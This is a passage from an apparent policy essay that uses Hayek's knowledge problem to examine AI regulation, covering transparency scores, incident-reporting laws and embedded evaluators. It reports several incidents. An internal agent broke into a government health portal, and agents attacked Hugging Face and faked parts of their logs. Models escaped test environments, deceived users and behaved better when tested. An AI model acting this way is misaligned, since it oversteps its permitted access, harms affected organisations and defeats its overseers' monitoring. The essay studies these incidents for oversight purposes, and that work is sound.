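Methyl bromide, a pesticide the treaty also covers, was much harder to regulate. Growers said which alternatives worked depended on the crop, the soil and the local pests, so committees had to consider strawberries, tomatoes and other crops one by one. In 2005, when rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, American exemptions amounted to more than a third of the country's 1991 consumption. Officials were making the case-by-case decisions that Hayek had warned about, and they often had to rely on what the growers told them.

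The treaty is good evidence that governments can prevent a defined harm without knowing much about the activities they restrict, but it is weaker evidence for a cap on AI. Refrigerator buyers want cold food and don't care which gas cools it, so a substitute could replace CFCs with little loss to them. The ability that makes an AI model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, is often the one customers pay for. In those cases, no substitute can remove the danger and still give customers what they want.

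Cheating is also easier to detect in the ozone case, because distant stations can measure banned chemicals in the air, while a secret training run emits nothing they could measure. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC began rising again, and scientists at air-monitoring stations traced much of the increase to eastern China. Production there stopped soon after they published their findings.

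## Who holds the knowledge that matters for AI risk

Scientists at air-monitoring stations could detect a banned CFC without help from the factory that made it, but a government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do usually has to ask the developer. The concentration reply is that this is manageable because there are so few developers. On this view, everyone with the knowledge an AI regulator needs could fit in one meeting room, whereas an economic planner would have to question millions of shippers, estate agents and café managers.

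The reply is easy to support with well-chosen examples. For instance, OpenAI knows how it trained its models and the public does not. But preventing a disaster may take several pieces of knowledge. The reply fails for that disaster if only people outside the companies have an essential piece, or if nobody does.

### What only the developers know

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its tendency to deliberately deceive users, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Outsiders could not have discovered this tendency by using the model, because they had no access to it. Frontier developers also have private knowledge of their training methods, how their staff use models internally and what goes wrong during tests. Outsiders had typically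 overestimated the computing power behind Claude models until Kaplan corrected them in December.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this knowledge companies publish. For the third and most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

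The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information such as a model's size and architecture.

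The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The latest fall is partly due to the researchers making the test harder by replacing some indicators and raising the standard for others. But companies also became less cooperative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs had published its training compute in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

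The low scores for training data and compute support the concentration reply. A company must know how much computing power it paid for, so if it publishes nothing, it is withholding information that a regulator could demand. Low scores for a model's effects are harder to interpret. A company that publishes nothing about how its model has changed hiring or medical practice may not know, and the index gives it the same score as a company that knows but doesn't disclose it.

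Developers can also learn secrets about the world outside their companies. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

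A small number of people therefore knew something that mattered to almost everyone who uses the internet, while everyone else had to guess. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes about ten days of alarming rumours about encryption and explains that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the systems people use. Anthropic had added to the confusion by just then publishing separate results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods.

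But protecting people from the weaknesses takes knowledge that the two companies lack. Somebody has to find each payment terminal, office server and hospital device that uses the affected methods, and replace those methods without stopping the device from working. Only the organisations that run the equipment know where it is and what depends on it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace the methods in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. A hospital with three technicians will probably need longer than these companies, which know exactly what is wrong and still need months.

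American agencies called publicly for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without explaining what the labs had found. An organisation can act on that advice without understanding the mathematics, just as a manufacturer in Hayek's tin example can use less tin without knowing which mine has closed. But the advice is a cruder signal than a price, which the manufacturer can compare with the cost of a substitute. A hospital cannot tell from a call for urgency whether to postpone buying a scanner.

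### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long developers can lack knowledge or keep it to themselves. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usual in public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI later found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

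The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months later:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI and, from September 11, Services Australia |

The 29 days fit the concentration reply well. One company had the information, and a government with the right to demand it would have known whom to ask. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI acknowledged it should have told Australia in August, and explained that it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account. The company also decided for itself which incidents to report. It judged that the agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its disclosure threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

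The 54 days are harder to reconcile with the reply. OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but nobody appears to have noticed the breach until the company's security team reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. That review began only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. If a regulator had summoned OpenAI's executives on July 1 and asked whether any of their agents had broken into a government website, they could honestly have said they knew of none.

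Reading a billion runs at one minute each would take a person about 1,900 years. A company therefore has to rely on filters and summaries, which can leave out the detail that matters, as Hayek said of the statistics that reach a central planner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had missed several signs of its models escaping from test environments. Hugging Face itself caught the attack on its systems. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

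The Australian government caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the email about 36 hours later and did not confirm the flaw until September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it several days after that.

A company with thousands of employees and billions of automated runs is no more a single mind than an economy is, but the concentration reply relies on treating a developer as one well-informed person. Because ownership of the records is concentrated, a regulator knows where to look, but somebody still has to turn the records into knowledge.

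### What users and maintainers know

Other knowledge never reaches the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more other companies adapt it for a purpose such as handling insurance claims, and an insurer uses it on customers. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how the insurer will use it, and the insurer, which knows its own business, may never have heard of those limitations.

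Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the insurer may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, a supplier may not realise it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. A regulator can overcome confidentiality by demanding documents, but this would not reveal a risk that no supplier has noticed, or one that appears only once the insurer starts using the system.

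In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) conclude more broadly that safety depends largely on where and how someone uses a model. This follows from their view of AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects on society will take decades and depend on the people and organisations that adopt it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords. A polite request for payment may come from a supplier or a thief, and a model that drafts it cannot check which. Email providers can see that the same message has gone to 10,000 strangers, and a company's accountant may know that it owes the supplier nothing.

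If the important defences are in email systems, banks and offices, much of the relevant knowledge is there too, and a regulator who talks only to frontier developers will miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, strengthening society's many defences so that society can absorb attacks and accidents. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

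Their argument is convincing for phishing, but it fits the Medicare breach poorly because that agent had no customer who knew its circumstances better than OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. Services Australia could have protected its portal better, but only OpenAI could have kept the agent off the live internet, as it has since done for such research. As models become able to do more harm before release, a plan can leave less to the people who adopt them later.

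Software security shows how concentrated and dispersed knowledge can each be useless without the other. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

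If maintainers' lack of time were the only obstacle to repairing the 4,866 flaws, one company could pay to solve the problem. Assuming each repair takes 20 hours to write, test and release, the work would take about 97,000 hours, or 54 years of full-time work. That is far too much for the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, but at $200,000 a year for each engineer it would cost about $11 million, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

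But an outside engineer would lack the maintainers' knowledge of their own systems. Closing a flaw in a program that reads image files might stop an old medical scanner from working, and the maintainer may know this only because a hospital complained after a similar change six years ago. So the shortage is probably of time from the few people who can judge whether a repair is safe. Someone could test this by giving finished repairs to some maintainers and money to hire engineers to others. Local knowledge is the bottleneck if the finished repairs sit unapproved and the hired engineers also wait for answers from the same few people, whereas if either kind of help clears the backlog, the problem was a shortage of labour.

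The count is not conclusive, because some of the flaws may have been reported recently and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. AI may also get better at learning how a program's users depend on it, which would make the maintainers' knowledge easier to transfer, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the café chain. For now, an AI company can find flaws centrally and quickly, but it needs thousands of other people to fix them.

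Teams of AI agents create another kind of knowledge, which depends on how each customer arranges the agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams on software and consulting tasks with single agents running the same model. It found that the teams could act less safely, even though each agent behaved well on its own. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in groups of people when everyone assumes someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

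A developer cannot forecast this behaviour by testing one agent, and according to the study, a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on others. The developer also cannot test every possible team. Five agents in different roles have 20 possible one-way message links between them, and a customer can allow or forbid each one. That gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, possible networks before anyone chooses the agents' tools and instructions.

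The remedies needed less local knowledge than the problem might suggest. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. A regulator could recommend either to every customer without knowing how any of them had arranged its agents. As with Hayek's pattern predictions, knowing the general cause is enough. But the researchers had to run experiments to learn which remedies worked, and a customer with an unusual team of agents would still have to check that they worked for that team.

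### What nobody knows yet

Some of the knowledge that a planner needs does not exist anywhere. This differs from dispersion, although both leave a central authority uninformed. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, such as how much a cap on training would lower the risk of a disaster. Each estimate contains an error peculiar to that expert, with variance v, and an error that all of them share because their field has misunderstood something, with variance w. If the individual errors are independent of each other and of the shared error, the average of the estimates has an error variance of

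w + v/n.

Averaging the estimates of 100 experts removes 99% of v, the variance of their individual errors, and none of w, the variance of the error they share. If v = 100 and w = 1, the typical error falls from about 10 for one expert to 1.4 for the average. If v = 1 and w = 100, it stays at about 10. People can likewise combine the dispersed facts Hayek described, which are more varied than 100 estimates of one number, but doing so doesn't supply facts that none of them knows.

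In AI safety research, for example, nobody has a method that reliably detects deception in every advanced model, and experts disagree about which lines of research might lead to one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could judge safety research by asking them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

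The experts agreed 77% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they share some judgement, part of which may be tacit. Language models learn from an enormous amount of published text, but with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing because its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

The experts would still disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The test measures only agreement, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to safer models. All the experts could choose the same proposal and be wrong, so a government that consulted them all could still adopt the field's shared mistakes. A government that funds safety research also has to choose its experts, a problem Hayek raised in 1945.

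Hayek thought competition could discover knowledge nobody yet has, as well as make use of knowledge that is dispersed. In his 1968 lecture "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he argued that competition is worth having because nobody can predict its results. Rival companies try different things, and customers' choices show which were worth doing. But he distinguished this from science, which looks for general facts that hold everywhere. Competition uncovers particular facts that are useful for a while, such as which café will do well on a certain street. Whether a technique detects deception in AI models is much closer to a general fact, and customers' choices may not show whether it does, because a safety technique can sell well without working.

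A planner who lacks dispersed knowledge has a reason to leave the decision to the people who have it. But if nobody has the knowledge yet, moving the decision from an official to a company does not make it better informed. The market's advantage in that case is that ten companies are likely to try more ideas than one ministry. A government can pay for findings that everybody may use. Companies tend to spend too little on those because rivals can copy the results for free, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A central programme would lose the variety of a market if it bet on one line of research, and companies racing each other would lose the benefit of shared findings if each kept its safety results secret.

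### How long the developers' lead lasts

The concentration reply also depends on time, because knowledge and abilities that a few companies have today may be common next year. A useful measure is the lag between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to put the lag at about three months on December 3. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

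Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, gives a similar figure of 4.4 months. It compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. If that length doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that closed models can do tasks

2<sup>L/D</sup>

times as long. With L = 4.4 and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, the ratio is about 1.74. A closed model that can manage a 12-hour task would have an open rival that manages about seven hours.

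Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Progress is unlikely to be that smooth, because Mozilla observes that the gap resets with each round of releases. A planner would do better to expect a recurring lag of a few months than to rely on a date when the lead disappears.

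Developers have a longer lead with models they have not released. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and open models take another three to catch up after release, a regulator has nine months in which only a few companies have models that capable. A government can lose months of that time before it hears of an incident. The Australian prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened, about as long as Raschka's entire lag. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's prediction that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" in hacking.

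AI abilities spread faster than the knowledge of how to produce them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can use it, alter it and study its failures, but cannot see everything that went into it. This is awkward for a regulator, because the danger may have spread to thousands of people while only the original developer knows the training methods.

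Discoveries can spread without anyone copying a model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, warns against assuming that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing down the research. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the labs' own announcement supports her warning. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within the same few months, and a third group with a similar model might do the same and tell no one.

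The newest abilities will probably stay concentrated among a few developers as long as building the best models costs enormous sums. But any particular ability seems to stay concentrated for months rather than years. A plan that works by questioning or restricting those developers can use that time to prepare everyone else, for example by getting software repaired or persuading DNA suppliers to check their customers. A plan with no measures for the period after an ability spreads will work only if the developers' lead lasts much longer than it has so far.

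### The reply for each risk

The concentration reply is most persuasive for a model that deceives its developer before release, because most of the existing evidence is inside one company. It holds for help with biological weapons as long as only a few companies have models capable of giving that help. It is weakest for the gradual loss of human control over institutions, where the best evidence is in the daily habits of people who use AI at work.

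| Risk | A few developers know | Many people each know a part | Nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that deceives its developer | How they trained the model and how it behaved in internal tests | Little before release | How to detect deception reliably, and which research will lead there |
| Help with a biological weapon | What unreleased models can do and how well their safeguards work | Which customers and orders look suspicious to DNA suppliers | How much a model's help raises the chance of a successful attack |
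| Cyberattacks by AI agents | What their agents have done, if someone has read the logs, and which flaws their models have found | How each program and network works, and what a repair might break | Which attacks remain unnoticed in the logs |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | What the weaknesses are, which the US government also knows | Where each organisation uses the affected methods | Which weaknesses later models will find |
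| Failures in teams of agents | How the model behaves alone | How each customer has arranged its agents | How a new arrangement will behave before someone tries it |
| Gradual loss of human control over institutions | How much people use their models, and for which tasks | Whether staff still check the AI's work and could manage without it | At what point an institution can no longer take control back |

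## Whether concentrated knowledge can reach the rule-makers

In his 1945 essay, Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Much of what frontier AI developers know, such as how to test a model for deception, is scientific. So a government could hire experts, give them a legal right to see developers' records, and act on what they report.

Hayek cautioned that this shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. He didn't pursue the point because he thought it a small part of the wider problem. It is a larger part for AI, where more of the relevant knowledge is scientific. A minister who can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one will also struggle to tell which advisers can. Patients have the same trouble choosing surgeons but can compare survival rates, whereas nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes. Many of the people with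 the most experience of frontier models work or have worked for the developers, and may favour them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, suggests a partial solution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are competent. A minister could then rely on open criticism among many experts instead of picking one. But developers want to keep much of that evidence secret.

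### Tacit, late or impossible to check

Some of what developers know is tacit. An engineer who has watched dozens of training runs may sense that one is going wrong, yet be unable to write a rule for recognising the next bad run. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found the same difficulty in physics laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of the laboratories he studied had succeeded from written instructions alone. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

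Hayek's argument leaves room for regulators to learn from the engineers they regulate. He wrote that a person's special knowledge is useful only if that person makes the decision or gives "active coöperation" to whoever does. A regulator is more likely to get such cooperation by sending its experts to work beside the engineers than by demanding documents.

Other knowledge is easy to write down but arrives late. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

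A delay also matters more when progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a 113-day-old report misses as much progress as a report more than seven months old would have missed before. General findings, such as that agents sometimes break out of badly secured tests, stay accurate for longer, so rule-makers who rely on them need new reports less often.

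The third difficulty is that officials may receive a conclusion in time but be unable to check it. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models came from an unusually thorough investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen of its staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR still wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

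Outsiders cannot do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot tell whether METR weighed it well. Access would not have settled everything, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

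Even a truthful summary can leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, but it added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

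In Britain, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11.

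Byrne's request shows that secrecy is a different obstacle from tacit knowledge. The information exists in writing, and Anthropic's stated worry is about its competitors. American drug regulators routinely see manufacturers' trade secrets, and the law forbids them to reveal those secrets. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same access on the same condition, but it could not give the regulator knowledge that engineers are unable to write down.

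### Duties to report

American states and the European Union already require developers to pass on some of what they know. The main duties to report incidents and internal risks are these:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |
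| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred |
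| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code, depending on the harm |

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they cannot make it learn sooner. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and the company then took another 29 to report it. If the breach had been reportable under all these laws, California's deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days, the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches by 24, and New York's by 26. Even under New York's deadline, the report could have come 57 days after the breach, rather than 83.

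California's quarterly summaries go further, because they cover models the public has never seen and don't depend on an incident occurring. But they have the same weakness as a planner's statistics. An official who reads that a company considers its internal agents low-risk cannot tell whether someone examined the agents' logs or just heard no complaints.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. They could pass on knowledge that no form covers, such as an experienced engineer's suspicion, but only if they are worried enough to report it. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These powers address the problem of checking better than a duty to report does, provided that the Commission knows what to ask for.

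### Government testers

A testing institute avoids the problem of trust by measuring a model's abilities itself. In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers have mostly given them access through voluntary agreements.

Government testers can also find things a developer has missed. In 2025, the American centre's staff found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the systems it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Here the officials had the knowledge first, and they gave it to the company in a form its engineers could check and use at once.

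Tests just before release come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in a model's development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and a tester with only the model cannot see those. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

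One remedy is to test models while they are still inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered one month.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing evaluators in a developer's offices should be the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, because they can watch people work and ask about what they see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators also received company equipment and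 workspace.

Anthropic gave up its power to block METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the earlier terms. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything.

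OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

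Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, by six people for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

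| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed models, records and tasks |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews in the assessment of August to October | Apollo Research may talk to approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before talking in substance to others |
| Veto | None | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
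| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information, and Transluce and Apollo Research can explain how this affects their conclusions |
| Delay | METR published a week after its assessment ended | OpenAI can request one |

OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with employees do the most to keep tacit knowledge from assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But an evaluator who must name the right employee in advance already needs to know roughly where the problem is. Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects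 to deepen the arrangement over time.

The terms still leave room for serious work. Mowshowitz reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. He calls the four assessors credible, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Neither company's programme gives a government the full evidence. METR has seen what Anthropic removed from its report, but the British committee has not. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The developers also choose the evaluators, and OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, so companies are making the selection that Hayek considered difficult. A law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and read their complete reports in confidence, which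 would keep most of the benefits of embedding evaluators.

### When AI writes the knowledge down

AI may itself make knowledge easier to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base a model on this idea, in which a headquarters and two café managers choose who will own the cafés. The parties cannot write a contract for every eventuality or enforce a promise to work hard, so ownership affects how much effort each finds worthwhile.

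The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party what its arrival adds, averaged over every order in which they could arrive. Because the two managers cannot form a group without headquarters, a manager's effort counts towards the full group in a third of the orders, towards a pair with headquarters in a sixth, and towards what the manager can earn alone in the remaining half.

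Let v be what a little more effort adds when one manager and headquarters run one café. Headquarters multiplies this by λ if it directs both cafés, and a manager who owns the café can realise a share α of it alone. The full group's part is the same under either form of ownership. If knowledge can move, central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2,

which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns both cafés, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. If knowledge cannot move, λ disappears from the left-hand side, because a second café is useless without its own manager's knowledge, and the inequality can never hold.

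Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes knowledge movable by making written records easier to search, by extracting skills from recordings of people at work, and by finding patterns that no person knew. They also allow for a headquarters that cannot read everything it receives. If it can handle only K of N local units, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

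With 1,000 cafés, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 100 of the cafés, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by about 12. If AI lets headquarters follow all 1,000, a factor of just over 1.2 would be enough.

A regulator has the same reading problem. Suppose a developer hands over a million records of what its agents did, and 20 of them show an agent escaping from a test. Officials who read 5,000 records at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 20. An AI system that catches 95% of the escapes and wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand would give them about 1,019 records to read, 19 of which show real escapes. As agents do more of a developer's research, more of it will be recorded in writing, including steps that an engineer would once have taken without explaining them to anyone.

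The model nevertheless fits a manager better than a regulator. A headquarters that owns a café also owns its records, and quickly finds out whether it has understood them. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. If the advice was bad, headquarters could see it in the day's sales. A regulator has to get the records from a company that may be reluctant to create them, and it has no daily figure that shows whether its rules are preventing catastrophes.

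Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that machine learning handles common patterns well but can fail in rare situations with little data. Catastrophes are the rarest events a regulator has to look for. The 95% in the example might hold for familiar escapes but be far lower for a new one. Officials also can't assume that an agent's record is genuine, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of theirs. They would also need to know whose AI was reading the records, because a developer's model might miss the same things the developer did. Anthropic, for example, gave METR free use of AI, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

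### Leaving decisions to the developers

If knowledge is hard to pass on, a society can let the people who have it make the decision. This was Hayek's solution for the economy, and for AI it would mean letting frontier developers decide when a model is safe enough to train or use. They can act on a tacit worry immediately, without persuading an official first. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

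But Hayek's person on the spot learns about other people's circumstances through prices, and no price reflects the risks a developer imposes on strangers. The threat of lawsuits partly makes up for this, but only for damages up to what the company could pay, as Shavell's work on liability implies.

Developers therefore lack much of the knowledge about harm to others. OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was too minor to disclose, although the institute's staff were better placed to judge what the institute's data could reveal about patients. Some of the missing knowledge is secret. When Anthropic built a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons in 2025, it needed a list of warning signs from the American agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Developers also know no better than Hayek's central planner how much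 risk people would accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software.

Developers don't know enough about each other either. A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know how dangerous its rivals' unreleased models are and which precautions have worked for them. Cotra writes that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share such details in private, and that what they publish is rarely specific enough to copy. An outside body can know more about the industry than any one developer does, even if it knows less about each developer's own models. For one month in early 2026, METR could examine the best internal models of four competing companies, which none of the four could do.

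## When preventing one harm means directing much else

Officials who enforce a ban on one thing may end up making decisions about many others. The scope reply applies to a plan that only removes a few options, but not to one that requires officials to decide who may have chips, which research may continue and whose purposes matter most.

### From public reports to a single project

An online argument in April 2024 produced proposals from both ends of the range. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argued that governments are bad at guarding against existential risks, partly because politicians care little about what happens outside their borders or after their terms end. He thought companies were better at weighing distant costs. A farmer about to retire, for instance, has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because doing so would lower the farm's sale price.

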